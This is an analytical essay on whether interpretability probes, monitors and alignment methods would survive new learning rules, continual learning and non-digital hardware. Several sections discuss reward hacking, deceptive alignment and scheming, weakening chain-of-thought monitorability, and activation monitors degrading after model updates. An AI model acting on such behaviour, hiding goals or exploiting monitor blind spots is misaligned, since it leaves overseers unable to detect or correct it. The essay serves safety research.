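Written reasoning doesn't depend directly on the learning rule, but a better rule could make it less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without writing anything down. A rule that lowered perplexity would probably have the same effect, as would further progress with backpropagation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that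 several properties that make AI systems monitorable are already weakening.

### Spiking networks

Researchers can record any part of a simulated spiking network, but they have to decide what to record. A unit that fires at 2 and 4 milliseconds has the same spike count as one that fires at 12 and 14. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) cites evidence that spiking networks can use spike timing, so a probe that only counts spikes could miss information. The paper also shows that researchers can adapt a standard kind of experiment to these networks. They can move single spikes to a neighbouring time step, note which moves change the network's answer, and replace parts of its internal state to study the effect.

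Saliency maps are harder to trust for spiking networks. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) described gradient-based explanations as elusive for these systems, with only a handful of methods available. The fraud-detection network gets around this by using a backward pass through its simulated time steps. But such a pass needs surrogate gradients, which come from a smooth curve that the network doesn't use when it runs. The map may therefore show a small effect for an input that has none, or fail to show that a tiny change would trigger a spike.

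Some interpretability methods for spiking networks don't use gradients. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) describes Spike Activation Maps, which use the intervals between spikes to show which parts of a picture mattered. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, translate a spiking network into logical statements and use a solver to find pixels that explain its classification. Their method guarantees that an explanation contains no completely irrelevant pixels, which SHAP, a popular method for ordinary networks, cannot do. But they tested it on handwritten digits, and logic solvers may be far too slow for a large language model.

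Circuit analysis would need new rules for interpreting attention. Some spiking transformers leave out the softmax, the step that makes attention weights add up to 1. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026) looks for a different mathematical description of attention without that step.

### Analog devices

Analog devices are the worst case for interpretability because their activations are voltages, currents or light. Reading them takes analog-to-digital converters, which use energy and space that the designers wanted to save. A probe on a layer with 4,096 units needs up to 4,096 readings for every token. Developers could build in readouts at a few layers for safety checks, but they would have to plan them before making the chip.

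Experiments on the device would also be noisy. Researchers usually find out what an activation does by running a network twice and changing only that activation between runs. Suppose the device's output varies randomly by about 0.1 from run to run and the change shifts it by 0.02. A single pair of runs would reveal little about the shift. Averaging 800 runs of each version reduces the noise in the difference to 0.005, which is small enough to detect the shift, but researchers would have to repeat this for every activation they study. The device would also have to return to the same starting state before each run.

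Whether interpretability methods would still work depends heavily on how the device learned. If developers train a network on ordinary chips and then transfer it to the device, they can study the digital original and check that the device behaves similarly. With mortal computation, where each device learns weights that only work on its own hardware, there is no digital original. Every device would need its own probes and sparse autoencoder, and findings from one device might not apply to another.

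### Weights that keep changing

If a system keeps learning while in use, interpretability tools built for an earlier version can fail without any error message. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of 1 and 0 for a harmful prompt and -1 and 0 for a harmless one. A probe that uses only the first unit can tell the prompts apart. If further training moves this information to the second unit, the activations become 0 and 1 for the harmful prompt and 0 and -1 for the harmless one. The old probe now gives both prompts a score of 0, although a new probe could still separate them.

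*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how often probes get worse when a model is updated. The study trained probes for four safety-related properties on language models with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Storing the weights less precisely lowered the score by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for whether the model would refuse a request were the most stable.

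Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so most of the information had moved rather than disappeared. Duan also repaired the old probes without labelled examples by realigning the new activations with the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. In the two-unit example, someone could run the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and notice that the second unit now behaves as the first used to.

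Unlike a model fine-tuned once, a continual learner would never stop changing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) finds that probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Realignment worked there too, but rotating the activations alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

Preventing the drift would be simpler, but it can make new tasks harder to learn. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image networks on a series of tasks while rehearsing examples from earlier ones. The networks stayed accurate on old tasks even though their activations for the same pictures gradually changed. When Si and Qin penalised this change, the networks still did well on the first task but learned new tasks less well. A developer who wanted a system to keep learning would therefore probably let it drift and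 update the probes. A sparse autoencoder can help track the changes. *From Weights to Features* (2026) trains one on the original model and measures how far each feature moves during later learning.

Realignment can't cover concepts that the model learns after researchers build their tools, because an old sparse autoencoder may have no feature for them. The work also multiplies if thousands of copies of the model learn separately. Taylor also warns that future systems may store memories as lists of numbers instead of text that people can read.

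### Does the learning rule change what a network learns?

Researchers already have to refit their tools for each new model. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes did no better than chance when moved between models trained from different random seeds. A new learning rule could cause a bigger problem by undermining general findings. One is that many high-level concepts correspond to simple directions in a network's activations, which is why simple probes work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) traces this finding to a series of probing studies, which examined models trained by backpropagation.

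There is good reason to expect some differences in the internal representations that other learning rules produce. *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) analyses extremely wide networks mathematically. With feedback alignment, the updates come to resemble the true gradient when the network learns new features, but with a Hebbian rule that uses only a single global error signal, the hidden features follow the statistics of the input instead of the task.

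Even changing the optimiser affects what a network learns. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) finds systematic differences between networks that share an architecture and learn by backpropagation but use different optimisers. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks trained on identical data with two optimisers relied on different features of the same pictures.

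*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) used a toy problem to compare two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a project in which people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. The evolved network had tidy, reusable parts, while the trained one split the same ideas into tangled fragments. The learning rule may not be the cause of this difference, because the people choosing pictures had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce tangled networks too.

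### Rules that make layers readable

Some alternatives to backpropagation make the middle layers of a network easier to interpret. If developers keep the small heads used to train SOLO's blocks, they can see a next-token prediction at several depths. In an ordinary transformer, researchers usually get these predictions with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to activations from the middle layers.

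Yin and colleagues compared the two approaches in 24-layer models with 1.3 billion weights. SOLO's early predictions agreed with the final prediction of the model trained by backpropagation 71% to 75% of the time, while the logit lens's agreed 16% to 51% of the time. After eight layers, including two layers of the head, SOLO had a perplexity of 29.4 on a set of 27 prompts, and the logit lens had a perplexity of 1,347.

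This comparison favors SOLO, because its heads learned to make early predictions and the other model's middle layers did not. In a fairer test on models with 40 million weights, Yin and colleagues skipped the heads and applied each model's final output layer directly to the blocks. SOLO's predictions agreed with those of a model trained by backpropagation about 60% to 75% of the time, compared with only 10% to 25% for a version in which each head had learned its own output layer. Both versions learned locally, so SOLO's readability must come from the shared output layer. Developers can also share an output layer across depths in a model trained by backpropagation, so they may not need a new learning rule to get this benefit.

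Forward Projection builds readability into the rule itself. O’Shea and Rajendran, in *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection* (2026), give each layer a target that combines its input with the correct label:

target = g(aQ) + g(yU)

Here a is the layer's input, y is the label, Q and U are fixed grids of random numbers, and g is a simple function. The computer then calculates the weights that best reproduce the targets, using one pass through the data and no error signal from later layers. Because researchers know Q and U, they can calculate the label implied by a layer's output. Suppose a layer has one unit, g leaves numbers unchanged, the input is 0.5, Q is 2 and U is 3. The input contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the target, so for a label of 1, the target is 1 + 3 = 4. If the trained layer produces 3.7, subtracting the input's contribution and dividing by 3 gives a predicted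 label of 0.9.

O'Shea and Rajendran used this to find the parts of heart recordings that pointed to a heart attack, and compared the results with a doctor's markings for 15 patients. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the layer readings scored 0.61, about the same as the 0.59 for GradCAM, a gradient-based method applied to a network trained by backpropagation. Their network diagnosed heart attacks less accurately than one trained by backpropagation, at 86.5% against 94.9%. The readings become uninformative when a layer fits its targets poorly, which could be a serious problem in harder tasks.

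### Comparisons with the brain

Researchers can also test how much the learning rule matters by comparing networks with human brain activity. They show the same pictures to people in a scanner and to a network, then check whether pairs of pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) did this for networks based on predictive coding. Its main version, in which no gradient passes between levels, matched the brain significantly better than two standard image networks in 7 of 14 comparisons and never significantly worse.

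But the same architecture also scored highly when trained by backpropagation, so the design and the training on video probably explain much of the result. Local learning did make some difference, as it gave the network's top-down predictions more information about brain activity that the bottom-up features lacked.

Smaller studies have produced unreliable results. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained one small architecture with four learning rules. In a brain area that responds to objects, no trained network matched the brain significantly better than another. In the first visual area (V1), feedback alignment came last. The paper's main claim, that an untrained network beat backpropagation in V1, has since proved to depend on how the data are analysed. A companion paper, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early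 Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026), originally reported that local rules keep early layers more brain-like. A correction in August 2026 withdrew this claim because of a software fault. With the fault fixed, predictive coding did worse than backpropagation.

### Do different learners converge?

If all good learners ended up with the same internal representation of the world, findings about today's models would probably apply to models trained by a new rule. Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, text and images are both projections of one underlying reality, so models that get better at either should move towards the same representation.

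One way to test this is to take a picture and its caption, find the ten nearest neighbours of each in an image model and a language model, and count how many they share. If they share four, the score is 0.4. With 1,001 picture-caption pairs, unrelated models would score 0.01 on average. Other measures compare all the distances at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that scores on these measures rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. Most of the apparent convergence on these measures then disappeared, but larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours.

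*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then compared which links the models shared. Better models agreed more on the links but much less on their lengths.

Other results are less encouraging. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the similarity between language models was 0.875 before they reached a decision but only 0.274 afterwards, so they may process a question similarly but work out the answer differently. Untrained models scored even higher than trained ones on the same measure, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. This weakens the evidence from *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained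 with Surrogate Gradient* (2023), which used the same measure and found fairly high similarity between spiking and ordinary networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that the correlations cited for the hypothesis may be accidental rather than signs of a shared picture of reality.

The convergence studies mostly compare standard models trained by backpropagation, so they provide little evidence about other learning rules. If the pattern You and colleagues found also holds across learning rules, a network trained with a new rule would represent many of the same distinctions, but in different places and with different strengths. Researchers would have to refit their probes but could keep looking for the same concepts.

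Someone could test this directly, with fairly little compute, by training the same transformer on the same text with backpropagation, SOLO and Dust, and then comparing the features that sparse autoencoders find in each. Two backpropagation runs with different random seeds would show how much the features vary when the training rule stays the same. The models should also reach about the same loss, because otherwise a difference in features might only mean that one model had learned less.

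## Would alignment methods and theory still apply?

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Apart from interpretability, it consists mainly of behavioural tests, written rules of conduct, training on human or AI feedback, and theory about the goals that training produces. Most of this work would carry over to a language model trained by another learning rule, because it depends on what the model does and how developers score it. It would be harder to apply to a system that kept learning after release, or one that learned mainly from rewards instead of human text. Developers could build either kind of system while still using backpropagation.

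### Tests and written rules

In a behavioural test, a tester gives a system an input and grades the output. The tester might ask for help making a weapon and check whether the system refuses. The same test works for a transformer, a spiking network or an optical device, as long as it can read and write text. Written rules of conduct also still apply, at least as a standard for grading answers.

Alignment tests would still run on a model that learned in a different way, but passing them might be weaker evidence that the model is aligned. Testers mostly look for failures they have seen before, such as flattering the user, and the new model might have failures that nobody has thought to test for.

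### Training on feedback

Feedback training needs a way to turn a score into a change in behaviour. Random search can do this directly because it needs only a score. The Forward-Forward algorithm could in principle treat good answers as real data and bad answers as false data, though it performs badly on language.

The most direct evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is

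loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities the model gives the preferred and rejected answers, q₊ and q₋ are the probabilities from a fixed copy of the model made before this training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as p₊ rises relative to p₋.

Huang and Galatolo (2026), in *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment*, reduced this loss without a backward pass in a model with 1.5 billion weights. For each layer, they compared the activations for the preferred and rejected answers, found a few directions in which these differed most, and changed the weights only along those directions. Another language model then judged the results on 500 prompts:

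| Comparison | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random changes against the starting model | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| Guided random changes against the starting model | 34.6% | 28.6% |
| Backpropagation against the starting model | 26.6% | 18.4% |
| Guided random changes against backpropagation | 34.2% | 33.0% |

Guided random search was about as good as backpropagation here, while plain random search made the model worse. The model trained with guided search also tied with the starting model less often than the one trained with backpropagation did, perhaps because noise changed more of its answers, making some better and others worse. Guided search cut peak memory from 26.9 to 11.1 gigabytes on long texts but needed three forward passes per update. The experiment shows that preference training without backpropagation is possible, but it used one small model and one main dataset, so it doesn't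 show whether the method works on leading models.

Some faults of feedback training come from the loss, so a learning rule that replaced backpropagation could have them too if it minimised the same loss. Suppose a model answers "No" with probability 0.3, "Never" with 0.3 and "Yes" with 0.4, and developers train it to prefer "No" to "Never". If the probabilities become 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78, the loss falls because "No" is now ten times as likely as "Never", but the model now usually says "Yes". This problem, called likelihood displacement, can make a model comply with dangerous requests that it used to refuse.

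*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this loss on the pairs most likely to cause trouble. The method changes the weights slightly at random and checks whether the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines many of these yes-or-no results into an update. This improved several families of language models, but as an addition to ordinary preference training, not a replacement.

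### Does random search hack rewards less?

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the developers did not intend. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported that evolution strategies led to less reward hacking than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to give short answers, using a reward that depended only on length. For "Name one primary color", the reference answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned full marks.

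Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, even though they had no such penalty and earned similar rewards. A stronger penalty also stopped the reward hacking in GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour weights that still score well after small changes. Suppose a nonsense answer earns a reward of 1, but only 20% of the slightly changed models still produce it and the rest earn 0, so the average reward is 0.2. If nearly every changed model instead gives a proper short answer that earns 0.9, the average is much higher. The researchers say this explanation still needs direct evidence.

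Even if it is right, a hack that survives small changes to the weights, such as flattering a human judge, would still score well. The protection may also shrink in very large networks, where evolution strategies have to use tiny changes and their updates approach the true gradient. The result comes from one model, one reward and four runs of each setting.

Searching over prompts instead of weights also leads to reward hacking. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used an automatic search to improve a model's instructions on tasks with exploitable rewards. The resulting instructions described the hacks in plain language, and deleting those passages made the model behave better while preserving its legitimate gains. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), an evolutionary search over prompts found about as many regulatory loopholes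 as reinforcement learning, but its strategies were less specific and less practical. A weaker search method may therefore produce less effective hacks without making the model any better aligned.

Evolution strategies may also have side effects that GRPO avoids. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. Both methods learned the tasks about equally well, but evolution strategies moved the weights roughly 90 times as far. Most of this movement was a random walk in directions that hardly affected the task, with a length of about

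√(α² × d × T / N)

where α is the step size, d is the number of weights, T is the number of steps and N is the population. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the formula gives 87 after one task and 173 after four. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0.

The movement had mixed effects on other abilities. General knowledge scores fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on instruction following, which is closer to alignment, rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

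Researchers disagree about whether the forgetting is inherent to evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises Qiu and colleagues for not thoroughly analysing how models degrade during continued training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replies that overfitting to the training examples better explains the earlier results, and that other abilities mostly survive under suitable settings. Hoy and colleagues' results partly support this reply, because performance on earlier tasks fell sharply with 300 steps per task but stayed fairly stable with 100.

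All of these models first learned language by backpropagation. There is almost no alignment evidence about models trained from scratch without it. Liu and colleagues used evolution to train a language model with about a billion weights, but they published its loss and no tests of its behavior.

### Theories about learned goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how a system can learn the wrong goal while scoring perfectly in training. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching doors in a maze, and every door is red. The program might learn to seek doors or red things, and both goals earn the same reward. If the doors later turn blue, a program that learned to seek red things will go to any red object instead.

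This argument requires only that training selects for results. Hubinger and colleagues note that the selecting process is usually some form of gradient descent, but they also use evolution as an example. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, yet many people choose not to have children.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that training won't change its goals. This has three conditions, none of which refers to gradients: the model must care about what happens after its next update, understand that training is selecting for certain behaviour, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

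Joe Carlsmith examines arguments about this kind of behaviour, which Carlsmith calls scheming, in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Some of them do depend on how training works:

| Argument | What it assumes about training | Would it apply to random search? |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns red things instead of doors | Both goals earn the same score | Yes |
| A model hacks its reward | The score has a loophole that training can find | Yes |
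| A model behaves well to protect its goals | Training changes or rejects models that behave badly | Yes |
| Scheming is likely because so many goals lead to it | Training doesn't strongly favour the other goals | Yes |
| Scheming is unlikely because it takes extra reasoning | Training penalises unnecessary computation | Probably, but perhaps with different strength |
| Training can't reach a scheming goal from an ordinary one | Training moves in small steps that each improve the score | Partly, because the steps are small but noisy |

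If a hidden goal never affects the score, the gradient doesn't push the weights towards removing it, but the noise might slowly damage it by moving the weights in a random walk. The noise could also damage a safety behaviour that the training tasks never exercise. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a more recent framework that makes the role of the learning rule easier to see. It predicts a model's motivations from how likely each one was to begin with and how strongly training selects for the behaviour it causes. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this loosely to updating a probability on evidence. Suppose a motivation to seek reward starts with a 10% chance and the intended motivation with 90%, and selection favours reward-seeking 20 to 1. The chance of reward-seeking rises to 200/290,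 or 69%. If it had started at 1%, it would rise to only 17%.

A new learning rule could leave the selection unchanged but alter those starting chances, for instance by making simpler or faster computations easier to learn. In that case, the theory would still cover the same dangers, but its estimates of how likely each one is might be wrong. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the framework also leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motivations, which would be a gap under any learning rule.

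### Systems that keep learning

The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single fixed model. If developers spend a week testing a system that updates itself every night, the system will have changed seven times by the time they have the results. Capability tests have the same weakness because, as Steven Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an AI might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

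Fine-tuning a model can weaken its safety training even when the new data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attempts to elicit harmful answers from two language models succeeded more often after the models were fine-tuned on ordinary maths, code or sentiment data. The paper treats this as a form of catastrophic forgetting and tries to prevent it with methods from continual learning.

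A system that learns without correct answers can also reinforce its own mistakes. In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), several randomly changed copies of a model answer the same question, and the most common answer earns the reward. If six out of ten copies make the same mistake, the system learns that mistake. The system could reinforce a change in its behavior in the same way, with no one outside the system to notice.

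Continual learning also changes the argument about deceptive alignment. If training never ends, a model with a hidden goal can't wait for it to stop. It might behave well for as long as the updates continue, or it might try to stop them. It would be hard to tell such a model from an aligned one with ordinary tests.

Developers could retest a model after a fixed amount of learning and keep the last tested version to fall back on. They would then have to test for as long as the model keeps learning, rather than once before release. They may need such a routine fairly soon. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That was too optimistic, but the problem could still be solved long before anyone replaces backpropagation.

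### Byrnes's case for different safety work

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that most safety work on language models won't be enough for the "brain-like" AI he expects next. This AI would use a learning algorithm, not yet discovered, that plans and pursues rewards using the same methods as the human brain. The closest existing system he names is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned by backpropagation. He says he does not mean spiking networks or evolutionary search. His argument is therefore about what a system learns from, not how it calculates its weight changes.

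Pretraining makes a language model more likely to write what people wrote in its training data. Byrnes thinks this explains almost all of what today's models can do. In his made-up example, the chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after reinforcement learning. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases. Models also learn human decency this way, and feedback training only has to favour better behaviour over worse.

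A brain-like system would observe people without automatically copying them. If it watched someone queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but it would join the queue only if it already wanted some. Its desires would come from a reward function written in code. If developers penalise the bad behaviour they catch, the system might learn either to stop behaving badly or to avoid getting caught, and Byrnes expects the second. He also doubts that weaker AI could supervise it, because a supervisor checking one decision in a six-month project would first have to learn most of what the system had learned.

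Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out what reward function would make an AI care about people, partly by studying how the brain makes humans care about each other. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, supports this approach. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues more broadly that findings about current models may not apply at all to powerful, human-like planners.

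The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt writes that feedback training, interpretability and control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI could do) would carry over to a system like MuZero. Greenblatt also expects any such change to be gradual, probably with language models as components of the new systems.

Greenblatt is probably right that most of the methods would still run. But feedback training on language models works by choosing among behaviours the models learned from human text, and it could be much weaker on systems without those behaviours. If Greenblatt is also right that new systems will contain language models, they would start with at least some of those behaviours. Byrnes himself thinks language models will become more dangerous as reinforcement learning shapes more of their behaviour, so researchers can already study part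 of the problem on existing systems.

### How to divide the effort

Let p be the chance that dangerous capabilities first appear in a system on which today's specialised methods mostly fail. Suppose a specialised project is worth 1 if those methods still work and 0.2 if they don't, while a more general project is worth 0.7 either way. The specialised project is worth 1 − 0.8p on average, so it is the better choice if p is below 37.5%. These values are illustrative, but they show why a modest chance of a shift doesn't justify abandoning work on current systems.

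The calculation changes when one area is already crowded. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If each doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same benefit, the best share of effort for each scenario equals its probability. If p is 10%, about a tenth of researchers should prepare for systems that today's methods don't fit, which is probably more than do so now.

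A new learning rule is only one way such a system could appear, and probably not the most likely. *My research agenda and work* argues that the most likely route to AI capable of taking over is a language model with added systems for continuous learning and for managing its own work. Research on keeping such a model aligned as it learns would be useful whether or not backpropagation is replaced. So would research on rewards without loopholes, because today's reinforcement learning already needs them.

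If dangerous capabilities arrive before a shift, as seems likely, aligned language models could also help adapt safety methods to the new paradigm. Byrnes welcomes such help but doubts that language models will ever be good enough to work as independent researchers. Language models have become much more capable since he wrote this in June 2025, but solving well-defined problems is different from judging whether a safety plan will work.

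Researchers could have little time to adapt. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most. In Astral Codex Ten's less extreme forecast, a new paradigm starts from wherever language models stop improving, so its first systems could already be very capable. Researchers can refit probes within days of getting a new model, but designing a safe reward function may take years, so that work has to start before anyone knows whether it will be needed.
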